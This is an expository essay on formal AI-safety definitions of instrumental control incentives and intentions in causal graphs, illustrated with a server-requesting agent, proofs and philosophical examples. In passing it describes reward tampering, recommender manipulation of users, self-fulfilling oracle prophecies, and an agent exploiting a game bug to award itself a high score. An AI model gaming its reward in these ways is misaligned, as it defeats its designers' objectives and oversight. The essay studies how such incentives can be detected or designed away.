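Carey and colleagues illustrate nested counterfactuals with a lecturer who cares about students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose going online would affect the results directly, because students could watch the lecture twice, and indirectly, because fewer would attend. To isolate the effect through attendance, we imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. The test result in this imagined case is a nested counterfactual because calculating it requires answering another counterfactual question,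 about attendance.

For an agent with an optimal policy π*, a variable X and a setting e, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the value that X would have in e if the agent made some other decision d. This value is X_d(e).
2. Return to the policy π*, with all its other effects, but hold X at X_d(e).
3. Recalculate the utility. The result is U_{X_d}(e).

Definition 17 in *Agent Incentives* compares the average of this utility with the average utility of the optimal policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context pa if, for every optimal policy π*,

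E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

A decision context is one combination of values that the agent might observe before choosing. The definition does not specify whether the inequality must hold for one alternative decision d or for all of them. Carey and colleagues' earlier version requires only one, as do the calculations below. If the inequality had to hold for every possible d, an agent with a deterministic policy could never have the incentive, because one possible d is the agent's actual decision, which leaves X unchanged.

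Everitt and colleagues describe the same test with two copies of the decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive is present if changing the copy that acts through X changes the agent's utility.

### The incentives of the server agent

The server agent observes nothing before it chooses, so it has only one decision context. Its only optimal policy is to request servers. The table shows what happens when one variable at a time takes the value it would have had without a request, while everything else still follows from the request.

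| Variable | Value without a request | Utility if easy | Utility if hard | Expected utility | Change from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (agent holds the servers) | 0 | 9 | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| T (agent finishes the task) | 1 if easy, 0 if hard | 9 | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| C (agent pays the fee) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +1 |
| L (colleagues go without) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The row for R matches the earlier case in which the servers break down after the agent has settled on its policy, so the agent pays the fee for nothing and gets 5. The row for T has the same numbers because the request affects the task only through the servers, and the servers affect utility only through the task. The agent has instrumental control incentives on R, T and C, but not on L.

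The last column contains what Judea Pearl calls natural indirect effects. Each is the average change in an outcome when a cause changes but affects the outcome only through a chosen intermediate variable. "Natural" means that the intermediate variable takes whatever value it would have had in each setting, which may differ between settings. In the row for T, for example, T keeps the value 1 in the easy setting because the agent would still finish the easy tasks without a request. Fixing T at 0 in both settings would give an expected utility of −1 instead of 5, because it would include failures that the missing request does not cause.

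In this example, the effects through the servers (−4) and the fee (+1) add up to −3, which is the whole difference between the two policies (9 − 3 = 6). This is because the finished task and the fee contribute separately to utility. If the agent paid the fee only for tasks it finished, the effect of losing the servers would depend on whether the fee was still due, and the two effects might not add up to the whole difference.

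### Costs, alternatives and observations

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on C even though it neither wants nor intends to pay the fee. The definition requires only a difference in utility, and avoiding the fee would raise utility by 1. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the decision's effect through a variable matters to the agent, whether that effect helps or harms it.

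The sign of the difference matters even when a variable looks like an obvious means to an end. If the task is easy with probability 0.95, the optimal policy is to make no request, which is worth 9.5. If R took the value it would have had after a request, the agent would have the servers without paying for them and get 10. There is therefore an incentive on R, even though the agent never requests servers. To predict what an agent will try to get, one needs to know whether the incentive exists, the sign of the difference, and what the agent would have to give up.

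The requirement that the difference appear under every optimal policy can, conversely, remove an incentive one might expect. Suppose the agent can either take servers from the shared pool or rent them from an outside company for the same fee. Both options are worth 9, so both are optimal. An agent that takes the pool servers would drop to 5 if they were missing, but an agent that rents has no use for them because it already has enough. The incentive on the pool servers is absent under one optimal policy, so the definition counts it as absent altogether. By the same reasoning, there is no incentive on the rented servers, even though any optimal agent gets servers from somewhere.

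A later version of the definition, in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), can handle this case because it extends the incentive from single variables to sets of variables. If we set both the pool servers and the rented servers to the values they would have had if the agent had done nothing, the agent loses all its extra servers under either optimal policy. Its expected utility drops from 9 to 5, so there is an incentive on the pair.

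An incentive also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the agent can see how hard the task is, so that its optimal policy is to request servers only for hard tasks. There are now two decision contexts:

- When the task is hard, the agent requests servers and gets 9. Without them it would get −1, so there is an incentive on R.
- When the task is easy, the agent makes no request and gets 10. Having the servers anyway would leave it at 10, so there is no incentive on R.

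Because the definition compares averages within a context, gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose an agent bets on a coin toss without seeing the coin and gets 1 if it wins. Its betting slip affects whether it wins, but replacing "heads" with "tails" on the slip leaves the chance of winning at one half, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the slip. If the agent sees the coin before betting, it always wins, and changing the slip would make it lose, so there is an instrumental control incentive.

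### The path criterion

Each of these calculations requires probabilities, utilities and structural functions, but the criterion in Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* requires only the graph. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility variable that passes through X. The path may end at X if X is itself a utility variable.

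The "only if" half of this theorem, which logicians call soundness, guarantees that the incentive is absent from every model whose graph lacks such a path. The proof relies on the fact that an intervention cannot change anything that is not downstream of it. To show this, we fix a setting and order the variables so that each one comes after all the variables with arrows into it. If a variable is not downstream of the intervention, none of its inputs is either, since a variable with a downstream input is itself downstream. So when we check these variables in order, we already know that each one's inputs keep their values. Its structural function and background variable also stay the same, so its own value does too.

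Take any model whose graph has no directed path from D through X to utility. Either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to utility, because two such paths would join to form the missing one. Choose any policy and any setting e.

1. If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision to d cannot change X, so X_d(e) is the value that X already has. Holding X at that value changes nothing, and U_{X_d}(e) = U(e).
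2. If no path leads from X to utility, holding X at any value at all leaves every utility variable unchanged. Again U_{X_d}(e) = U(e).

The two utilities are therefore equal in every setting, so their averages are equal in every decision context, under any policy and for any d. This means there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

Carey's version for sets of variables needs only one more step. Variables in the set that are not downstream of the decision keep their values, and those that are downstream have no directed path to utility, so the decision cannot affect utility through the set.

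The other half of the theorem requires only one model with the incentive for each graph that has the path. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are fixed at 0. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

In the server graph, R and T lie on the path D → R → T → U, and C lies on D → C → U. No path leads from L to U, or from D to the difficulty of the task, so the arrows alone rule out incentives on L and on difficulty. Designers can use the criterion to look for a design that lacks a path they consider dangerous. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers have used it to analyse the manipulation of users by recommender systems and reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its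 reward.

The 2019 paper illustrates such a redesign with a question-answering system. The system earns a reward for each correct answer, but people read the answers and act on them. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. Because an answer can affect the world, and the state of the world affects the reward, the system may have an incentive to issue self-fulfilling prophecies.

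The paper considers a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was correct. The graph for heads has no arrow from the world to the reward, and the graph for tails has no arrow from the answer to the world. Neither graph contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the world. In the tails case the state of the world still has value of control, but the system cannot influence it.

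### What the graph leaves open

The oracle also illustrates a weakness of the path criterion, which can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. If we draw one graph for the whole procedure, with the coin as a variable, it has to include every arrow that matters for either outcome of the coin flip. The graph then contains a path from answer to world to reward, so the criterion allows for an incentive. But the model has no such incentive, because in every setting one of the two arrows has no effect, and replacing the state of the world by its value under another answer never changes the reward.

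Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. A proof might follow the pattern of the known result that if a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph. The coin bet and the oracle would then be exceptions that require precisely balanced probabilities or deliberately disabled arrows. But safety researchers most want to apply the criterion to deliberately designed systems, so such exceptions may be more common in practice than the mathematics would suggest.

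The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The server graph does not distinguish the incentive on R from the one on C, although losing the servers would lower the agent's utility by 4 and avoiding the fee would raise it by only 1. Calculating these amounts requires the full model.

Even the yes-or-no answer requires knowing the correct arrows. Carey argues that designers often know them, because many follow from the designers' own choices about what the agent observes and is rewarded for. In other cases, designers may know too little to draw the graph, or have so much experimental data that they can measure the behaviour they care about directly. Some situations do not fit a single fixed graph, because earlier choices affect which events can happen and in what order. Game trees represent these situations better.

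A missing arrow can be a dangerous mistake if the agent can find the connection itself. The 2019 paper mentions that players have made the video game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. In principle, an agent could use such a trick to give itself a high score without playing the game properly. A designer whose graph had no path from the agent's moves to the scoring code would conclude that the agent could not have an incentive to control that code.

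### Several decisions

Carey extends Definition 17 to agents that make several decisions by fixing the rules for all decisions except one and applying the single-decision test to the remaining one. The result can depend on which rules one fixes. Suppose an agent opens a combination lock by choosing two digits in turn, and both have to be 9. If it has chosen 9 first, the second digit matters, because changing it to 4 would keep the lock closed. If it has chosen 8 first, the lock stays closed whatever it does next, so there is no incentive on the second digit.

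Carey therefore defines four versions of the incentive, each of which implies the next. The incentive may be present

- under every policy for the other decisions,
- under every optimal policy,
- under at least one optimal policy, or
- under at least one policy of any kind.

The incentive on the lock's second digit exists under every optimal policy, because they all start with a 9, but not under every policy. One can redraw the other decisions as chance variables and apply the path criterion to the remaining decision. If no path runs from that decision through X to utility, it has no incentive on X in any of the four senses.

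Holding the other decisions fixed is not always realistic. The test involves a hypothetical change to the environment, and Everitt and colleagues point out that whoever makes the other decisions might adapt to it. They suggest using the single-decision criterion only when nothing else adapts. With several agents, the criterion can miss some incentives and wrongly indicate others. According to Carey, an agent that can observe another's policy and respond to it strategically may create routes of influence that the graph does not show. Knowing that the other agents act in their own interest may also rule out incentives that a single-agent graph admits.

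Whether there is an instrumental control incentive can even depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent. Carey gives the example of a program that uses Q-learning, which learns to estimate the reward from each decision in each state and picks the decision with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, its decision influences the next state, which influences the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the component that picks the decision, with the estimate as its utility, the graph admits no such incentive. The estimate depends only on the current state and the decision, so no path to it runs through the next state, and any influence on the next state counts as a side effect. Both models describe the same program, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned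 to getting reward under either model.

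## The shared graphical condition for intentions and control incentives

The path criterion for control incentives also applies to intentions. Ward and colleagues prove this in two theorems about models with a single decision D:

- Theorem 10: if an agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in some setting, a directed path runs from D through O to a utility variable.
- Theorem 11: if a graph has such a path, then in at least one model with that graph, an agent intentionally causes an outcome of O.

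Together, the theorems show that a graph admits an intention on O if and only if it has a directed path from the agent's decision through O to the agent's utility. An agent can only cause what its decision influences, and it only has a reason to cause what influences its utility.

A variable meets the criterion if it lies on a directed path from the decision to utility. In the server graph, R, T and C meet it, as they did for control incentives. The agent intends to hold the servers and finish the task but not to pay the fee, and the graph alone cannot show this difference.

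### Why an intended outcome needs a path

Theorem 10 holds for any policy, optimal or not, and for any reference set. The proof shows that guaranteeing O makes no difference when the path is absent, so O cannot then belong to a minimal set.

Suppose an agent follows π and intentionally causes the outcome of O. By definition, some alternative policy π̂ becomes at least as good as π once we guarantee a minimal set of outcomes, including O's. If the graph has no path from D through O to utility, either no path leads from D to O or none leads from O to utility.

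1. Suppose no path leads from D to O. Switching from π to π̂ then changes neither O nor anything upstream of O. If we have guaranteed other variables upstream of O, they too are beyond the decision's influence, so the guarantee gives them the values they would have had anyway. O therefore already has the value we want to guarantee.
2. Suppose no path leads from O to utility. Fixing O at any value then leaves every utility variable unchanged, whatever else we have guaranteed.

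In both cases, π̂ has the same expected utility whether or not we guarantee O. The inequality therefore still holds if we drop O from the set, which contradicts the assumption that the set is minimal. So the path must exist.

Ward and colleagues' proof of the first case compares O under the two policies without considering the other guaranteed variables. The same shortcut led to the problem with their corollary in the silent alarm example. Theorem 10 avoids this problem because it requires that there be no path from D to O, which is stricter than requiring that O be the same under both policies. The alarm is silent under either policy, but the graph has an arrow from D to the alarm, so the theorem does not rule out an intention to keep it silent.

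### Why every path allows an intention

To prove Theorem 11, we need only one suitable model for each graph that has the path. As in the corresponding proof for control incentives, each variable on the path copies the one before it. Any other arrows have no effect, which is allowed because a variable need not depend on every variable with an arrow into it. Any other utility variables are constant.

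One example is the path D → A → O → U, where every variable is 0 or 1. The agent's policy is to choose 1, and the only alternative in the reference set is to choose 0.

| Decision | Guarantee | A | O | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | O = 1 in every setting | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If O = 1 is guaranteed, choosing 0 is as good as choosing 1, so the inequality in the definition holds as 1 ≤ 1. The guarantee is also minimal, because choosing 0 is worth 0 without it and would be worth 0.5 if it covered only settings with a total probability of 0.5. The agent therefore intentionally causes O = 1 in every setting that has a positive probability.

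The same construction works for longer paths and for paths that end at O. When variables have more than two possible values, Ward and colleagues order the values and let each variable on the path pass its highest or lowest value to the next.

### What coincides

Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* gives the same criterion for control incentives. A graph therefore admits an intention on O if and only if it admits an instrumental control incentive on O. The copying model contains both, because choosing 1 is the only optimal policy and giving O the value it would have had under the other decision lowers utility from 1 to 0. So every graph with the path has a model in which the agent both intends an outcome of O and has a control incentive on O.

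Ward and colleagues consider this a key result and conclude that intentions, as they define them, correspond to instrumental goals. They acknowledge that the two definitions differ, since intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from the decision's influence through a variable. But both require that the agent can influence the variable and that the variable affects its utility. Their coffee robot example also supports the link between intentions and instrumental goals, since the robot intends the steps it must take to get the coffee.

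Despite these theorems, intentions and control incentives can differ in a particular model. A graph admits an intention if at least one model with that graph contains it, so other models with the same graph may lack it. In the server model, for example, the agent has a control incentive on the fee but does not intend to pay it.

Two concepts can share a graphical criterion and still differ, as value of control shows. For variables downstream of the decision, value of control has the same criterion as intentions and control incentives. Carey and colleagues still saw a need to replace value of control with the control incentive, because an agent can value control over something it cannot bring about.

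The word "instrumental" is also too narrow for the condition. Everitt and colleagues point out that a variable can be at the end of the path as well as along it. Mr Jones's green grass is at the end of the path from his sprinkler, and he wants it for its own sake. In the server graph, the agent values a finished task directly and the servers only as a means, but both meet the condition. The theorems therefore match intentions with final goals as well as instrumental ones.

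### An earlier notion of intention

*Agent Incentives* had already likened control incentives to a notion of intention from psychology, developed by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. To explain how people judge trolley problems, they represent a bystander's choice as a graph with decision, chance and utility variables. They work out the optimal policy and then find the "best foreseen outcome", the possible result of that policy with the highest product of utility and probability. An intention is a smallest set of variables, with their values in that outcome, whose removal from the graph would change the optimal policy.

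In the ordinary trolley problem, saving the five people has a utility of 5 and the death of the man on the side track has a utility of −1. If we remove the variables for the man, the bystander still diverts the trolley. If we remove those for the five, diverting the trolley brings only the loss of 1, so the bystander leaves it alone. The bystander therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the man. In the loop variant, the bystander intends the collision but not the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion when they model the collision and the death separately.

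Removing a variable takes away a reason to act, whereas guaranteeing its outcome provides the desired result without the action. Either can change the agent's policy, but removal can do so even when the agent has no influence over the variable. Suppose the difficulty of the server agent's task is a chance variable, and removing it leaves a task that is always easy. The agent would stop requesting servers, so a test based on removal could count the difficulty as intended. Guaranteeing the difficulty that the task would have had anyway changes nothing. This is why Ward and colleagues' definition requires a path from the decision to the intended outcome.

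The later definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner uses guarantees, and Everitt and colleagues note that it leads to the same graphical condition as control incentives. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues also describes control incentives as closely related to intent and proves the same criterion for both.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

Ward and colleagues prove their theorems for models whose background variables are independent of one another. A contextual intervention can break this independence by making several variables depend on the same background variable. They point out that this does not affect the proof of Theorem 10, since the guaranteed values come from the original model. The version of the proof given above does not need independence, because it compares the two policies within each setting and uses the probabilities of the settings only to average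 the results. If difficult tasks tended to arrive when the server pool was busy, for example, the agent's request would still have no influence on the difficulty.

The restriction to one decision matters more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading for one person. A bystander can divert it onto a side track with five people on it, then use a second switch to send it onto an empty branch before it reaches them. If we treat only the first switch as a decision and assume that nobody will touch the second, the bystander appears to be sacrificing five people to save one. We have to include both switches to show that the plan is to save everyone. A single-decision model can do this if we treat the whole plan as one choice of policy.

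That solution does not work if other parts of the system adapt separately. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic to predict the actual reward. If we hold the critic's scores fixed, no path leads from the action through the state of the world to the actor's score, so by Theorem 10 the actor cannot intend to change the world. But the critic's scores adapt to the actual rewards, which depend on the state of the world, so the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control that state.

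### A missing arrow

The theorems also assume that the graph is correct. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows how a missing arrow from a variable to utility can lead to the wrong conclusion about incentives, and the same is true of intentions.

Suppose the server agent's evaluators compare its output with its colleagues' output, so that it gains 3 extra units of utility when they have no servers. Its utility is now U = 10T − C + 3L, and the graph should have an arrow from L to U. A designer who does not know about the comparison would omit this arrow and conclude that the agent cannot intend its colleagues' shortage.

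With the bonus, requesting servers is worth 9 + 3 = 12, and not requesting them is still worth 6. The table shows how much not requesting them would be worth with various guarantees.

| Guaranteed outcomes | Expected utility of not requesting | At least 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the hard setting | 10 | No |
| Shortage in both settings | 6 + 3 = 9 | No |
| Servers in the hard setting, shortage in the easy setting | 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 11.8 | No |
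| Servers in the hard setting, shortage in the hard setting | 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 11.2 | No |
| Servers in the hard setting, shortage in both settings | 10 + 3 = 13 | Yes |

Only the last combination is enough, and no smaller part of it would suffice. The agent therefore intends its colleagues to go without servers in both the easy and hard settings.

Adding the arrow makes this intention possible but does not guarantee it. If the bonus were only 0.5, requesting would be worth 9.5. Guaranteeing the servers in the hard setting would make not requesting worth 10, which is already more than 9.5 without also guaranteeing the shortage. The shortage would therefore be a side effect, even though the graph would be the same as with a bonus of 3.

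For intentions, the relevant graph is the agent's own model of the world. If the agent wrongly believes it will get a bonus of 3, it intends the shortage. A designer who checked an accurate graph of the world would miss this intention.

When in doubt about an arrow, it is safer to include it, because a missing arrow can make the designer rule out an intention that the agent has. An unnecessary arrow can only stop the designer from ruling out an intention that the agent lacks, but a graph with too many arrows lets the designer rule out very little.

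### What the check can establish

If the graph is correct, the path criterion can rule out an intention without knowing the agent's policy, the probabilities or the size of the agent's utilities. The choice of reference set doesn't matter either, because Theorem 10 holds for every reference set. In an extended version of Carey and colleagues' lecture example, the lecturer's decision to put a lecture online cannot influence how many students are ill, how many graduate students are in the class, or what reviewers thought of the lecturer's latest paper. The criterion therefore rules out an intention to affect any of these, however much the lecturer cares about test results.

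As with control incentives, the criterion can never show that an intention is present. For example, if every structural function ignores its inputs, the decision influences nothing, so the agent cannot intentionally cause any outcome further along the path. Determining whether a particular agent has the intention requires applying the full definition or studying the agent's behavior.

The graph also does not show whether an agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Suppose the designers want the server agent to consider its colleagues, so they subtract 4 from its utility when the colleagues go without servers. This adds an arrow from L to U, and the graph now admits an intention on L. Requesting servers is now worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent makes no request and gets 6. If the colleagues were guaranteed to keep their servers, the agent would request servers and get 9. It therefore intentionally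 causes L = 0, meaning that it intends to avoid the shortage. A check for intentions on L would flag this agent but pass the original one, which is indifferent to its colleagues.

Correctly finding that an agent does not intend a harm may provide little protection against it. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions. This applies to intentions too. The original server agent does not intend to deprive its colleagues of servers, but they go without whenever it requests servers for itself.

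## Where intentions and control incentives differ within one model

Intentions and instrumental control incentives share a graphical criterion but can still differ within one model, as the fee in the server example shows. They differ because we hold different things fixed when we test for them. To test whether an agent intends an outcome O, we switch its policy from π to an alternative π̂ but keep O as it was under π. To test for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the policy π and switch O to the value it would have had under π̂.

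For the server agent, each choice can be combined with each value of R, which gives four expected utilities.

| | Servers as after a request | Servers as without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the request | 9 | 5 |
| Agent makes no request | 10 | 6 |

The top-left cell (9) is the agent's actual situation. The intention test compares it with the cell below (10), where the servers arrive without a request. The incentive test compares it with the cell beside it (5), where the agent pays the fee and gets nothing.

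### Splitting the advantage of a policy

A short identity connects the intention test to the agent's reasons for preferring π to π̂:

E_π[U] − E_π̂[U] = (E_π[U] − E_π̂[U with O as under π]) + (E_π̂[U with O as under π] − E_π̂[U])

The identity holds for any outcome and any two policies because the middle quantity cancels. The left side is the whole advantage of π over π̂. The first bracket is the *remaining advantage*, which π would still have if O were going to happen anyway. The second is the *value of the guarantee*, which is what an agent following π̂ would gain if O were going to happen anyway. For the servers, 9 − 6 = (9 − 10) + (10 − 6), so the whole advantage of 3 is the sum of a remaining advantage of −1 and a guarantee worth 4.

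An outcome passes the intention test by itself when the remaining advantage is zero or less, that is, when the value of the guarantee is at least as large as the whole advantage.

The control incentive depends on a quantity that is missing from the identity, the *loss from switching O alone*:

E_π[U] − E_π[U with O as under π̂]

In the table above, this loss is the difference between the columns in the top row (9 − 5), and the value of the guarantee is the difference between the columns in the bottom row (10 − 6). Both are 4 here, but they can differ if the usefulness of O depends on the other effects of the agent's decision.

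Carey and colleagues note that the control incentive is a natural indirect effect. The intention test instead uses the natural direct effect, which is the change in utility when the decision changes but O keeps its original value.

### Four combinations in the server example

An outcome can be intended, subject to a control incentive, both, or neither. The original server model contains three of these combinations. For the fourth, suppose a request delivers two blocks of servers, B1 and B2, either of which is enough to finish a hard task. Requesting is still worth 9 and not requesting 6.

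| Outcome | No request, outcome guaranteed | Remaining advantage | Intended? | Request, outcome switched | Loss from switching | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (R) | 10 | −1 | Yes | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Colleagues' shortage (L) | 6 | 3 | No | 9 | 0 | No |
| Fee (C) | 5 | 4 | No | 10 | −1 | Yes |
| One redundant block (B1) | 10 | −1 | Yes | 9 | 0 | No |

There is an incentive on the fee because the incentive test does not depend on whether the difference is positive or negative. Intention requires a benefit large enough to cover the whole advantage of the agent's policy, so an outcome can also fail to be intended because its benefit is too small. When the evaluators' bonus for the colleagues' shortage was only 0.5, losing it would have left the agent 0.5 worse off, so there was an incentive on the shortage. But the agent did not intend the shortage, because guaranteed servers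 were enough to make it drop its request, with or without the bonus.

The redundant blocks show the opposite disagreement. If B1 were going to arrive anyway, the agent would make no request and save the fee, so it intends to get B1, and likewise B2. But once it has made the request, losing either block leaves it no worse off, because it still has the other. The agent therefore has no control incentive on either block, even though getting at least one of them is its only reason for paying the fee.

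Carey's version of the control incentive for sets of variables identifies an incentive on the pair of blocks that the single-variable version misses, because expected utility falls from 9 to 5 if both blocks disappear together. For intention, by contrast, each block counts separately, and the pair is not minimal.

The two notions agree again if a hard task needs both blocks. Guaranteeing only one block leaves the alternative's utility at 6, while guaranteeing both raises it to 10, so the pair is minimal and the agent intends each block. Losing either block after a request lowers utility to 5, so each also carries an incentive. The incentive test fails to detect means when they are redundant, so the more spares an agent collects, the less incentive it has on each one.

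### When an intended outcome must carry an incentive

The identity shows when the redundant-block case cannot arise. Suppose that

- O passes the intention test by itself when we guarantee it in every setting,
- π is the only optimal policy, and
- O's effect on utility does not depend on the decision's other effects, so that in any setting, changing O from one value to another changes utility by the same amount whichever policy produced everything else.

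Then there is an instrumental control incentive on O. The proof takes four steps.

1. Since π is the only optimal policy, its whole advantage over π̂ is positive.
2. Since O passes the intention test, the remaining advantage is zero or less. By the identity, the value of the guarantee must be positive.
3. Since O's effect does not depend on the decision's other effects, the loss from switching O alone equals the value of the guarantee. It is therefore positive too.
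4. If the agent observes nothing before it decides, this loss is all that the incentive requires. If it does observe something, the loss is an average over decision contexts, so it must be positive in at least one of them. In that context, the decision that π̂ prescribes is the alternative decision d that the definition needs.

There is only one optimal policy, so the incentive does not need to be checked against others. The servers meet all three conditions because they are worth the same whether or not the agent has paid a fee. Block B1 fails the last condition because it is worth 4 to an agent without B2 and nothing to an agent with B2.

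The requirement to guarantee O in every setting matters when O helps in some settings and does harm in others. Suppose a bookmaker pays 3 to anyone who bets on a fair coin, and the bet itself wins or loses 10. Betting is worth 3 on average, and not betting is worth 0. If the agent were guaranteed a betting slip only when the slip was going to win, not betting would be worth 5, more than the 3 from betting, so the agent intentionally causes itself to hold a slip in the winning setting. But the agent has no control incentive on the slip, because it would still expect 3 if it kept the bookmaker's payment and lost the slip, whose wins and losses cancel on average.

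An outcome the agent intends only as part of a larger set can also lack a control incentive. In the earlier alarm example, the agent intends the alarm's silence together with the servers, because unrequested servers would set the alarm off. But the alarm is silent with or without a request, so switching it to the value it would have had without one changes nothing.

### A student who wants good grades and a job

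Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student deciding whether to study. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job each add 10, so studying has a total utility of 19 and not studying has a utility of 0. Either the grades or the job alone would be reason enough to study. They write that, intuitively, the student intends to get both.

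Their definition gives a different answer. Guaranteeing good grades makes not studying worth 20, because the job follows from the grades, so the student intends the grades. Guaranteeing only the job makes not studying worth 10, which is less than 19. Guaranteeing both gives 20 again, but the grades alone were enough, so the pair is not minimal. The student therefore does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit the philosopher Sander Beckers with pointing this out.

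The job gets left out because the grades are both valuable in themselves and a means to the job. Guaranteeing what the student likes about the grades therefore also guarantees the job. To separate the two, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and attach the value of 10 to it. Guaranteeing either the feeling or the job alone makes not studying worth 10. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 20, so the feeling and the job form a minimal pair and the student intends the job.

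Separate utility variables have the same effect under Ward and colleagues' definition, which allows guarantees on utility variables as well as on chance variables. With a single utility node, the job is not intended. If the grades and the job have separate utility nodes, we can guarantee the utility of good grades without guaranteeing the grades themselves. That makes not studying worth 10, and adding the job to the guarantee brings it to 20. The job now belongs to a minimal pair, so it is intended. The student's preferences among the options are the same in both models, because the separate nodes add up to the original utility.

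Grades and the job both have a control incentive, whether the model has one utility node or several. If the student studies and gets good grades but no job, utility drops from 19 to 9. If the student studies but gets poor grades, they don't get the job either, and utility drops to −1.

The single-node model's answer is hard to defend as a claim about the student's reasons. A student who would have studied for the job alone, and who gets the job by studying, has the job as a reason for studying. Splitting the utility gives the better answer, but it relies on a strange hypothetical in which the student has poor grades and still enjoys the benefits of good ones.

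### A host who relies on grateful guests

In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, the disagreement is harder to attribute to how the utility nodes are drawn. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes someone who wants to throw a party to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not throw it if that meant cleaning up alone. But the guests will feel indebted to the host and help clean up, so the host goes ahead.

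Suppose the fun is worth 10 to the host and cleaning up alone is worth −15. The party causes the fun, the mess and the guests' gratitude, and the host has to clean up alone only if there is a mess and no gratitude. Throwing the party is therefore worth 10, and not throwing it is worth 0.

- To test for a control incentive, we keep the party and remove the gratitude. The host is left with the mess and gets 10 − 15 = −5, so there is an incentive on gratitude.
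- To test for intention, we cancel the party and keep the gratitude. There is no fun and no mess, so the host gets 0, which is less than 10.

Larger sets do not help. Guaranteed fun alone makes cancelling worth 10. Gratitude could add something only if we also guaranteed the mess, and a set that leaves out both does at least as well. The host therefore intends to have fun but not to make the guests grateful.

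Kamm reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. In her view, the host throws the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. The primary reason for the party is fun. The mess would defeat that reason, but the guests' gratitude prevents this. Kamm calls the principle she bases on the distinction between "because" and "in order to" the Doctrine of Triple Effect, since it adds a third category to intended and merely foreseen effects.

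Liao contrasts this host with one who is running for a country club's board and throws a party so that the guests will feel indebted and vote for him. Suppose their votes are worth 10 and the party costs 1. If the guests were going to feel indebted anyway, he would skip the party and get 10 instead of 9, so he intends their gratitude. Both hosts have a control incentive on gratitude, and only the intention test distinguishes them.

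The comparison also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. Suppose the host in Kamm's case could have invited strangers, who would have been just as much fun but would have felt no debt. That party is worth −5, and guaranteed gratitude raises its value to 10, the same as the actual party. Compared with inviting strangers, inviting friends does intentionally cause gratitude. This seems right, because the host chose friends over strangers only for the prospect of help, even if that is not the reason for having a party.

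### Kamm on the counterfactual test

Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, defends a version of the Counterfactual Test from philosophy as useful evidence of intention. In her version, the outcome was intended if its absence would have given the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to another act that does produce it. This holds even if the agent would have continued for other reasons.

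Kamm's test, like the control incentive, keeps the act and removes the outcome. The main difference is that Kamm's test counts only outcomes whose absence would be a drawback, so it excludes the server agent's fee. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the test would count the student's job, the party guests' gratitude and even the bonus of 0.5 for the colleagues' shortage.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a simple test in which the act has no impact on the outcome. This test is less specific than their formal definition, because an act can have no impact either when the outcome will happen anyway or when it will not happen at all. Both cases give the same result for the servers, since the agent makes no request if servers are guaranteed or if it knows that they are broken. The results differ for the party. A host whose friends already feel indebted still throws the party, but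 a host whose friends will never feel indebted does not. The formal definition uses the case where the outcome is guaranteed, so it agrees with Kamm about the party.

Kamm argues that an effect can count as intended under the Counterfactual Test when it is not. In her example, an attack on a military facility will also kill civilians, and the community's grief will keep it from rebuilding the facility quickly. The attackers would call off the bombing if they expected the facility to be rebuilt quickly, so they would have a reason not to bomb if no civilians would die. Kamm thinks they may still not intend the deaths. She compares them to someone who goes on living because they will not be in pain, but who does not live in order to avoid pain.

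She adds a second test to tell the two kinds of case apart. Suppose the attackers destroyed the facility and then found that no civilians had died. She concludes that they intended the deaths only if they would then do something else to cause them, given an easy, risk-free and undetectable way to do so.

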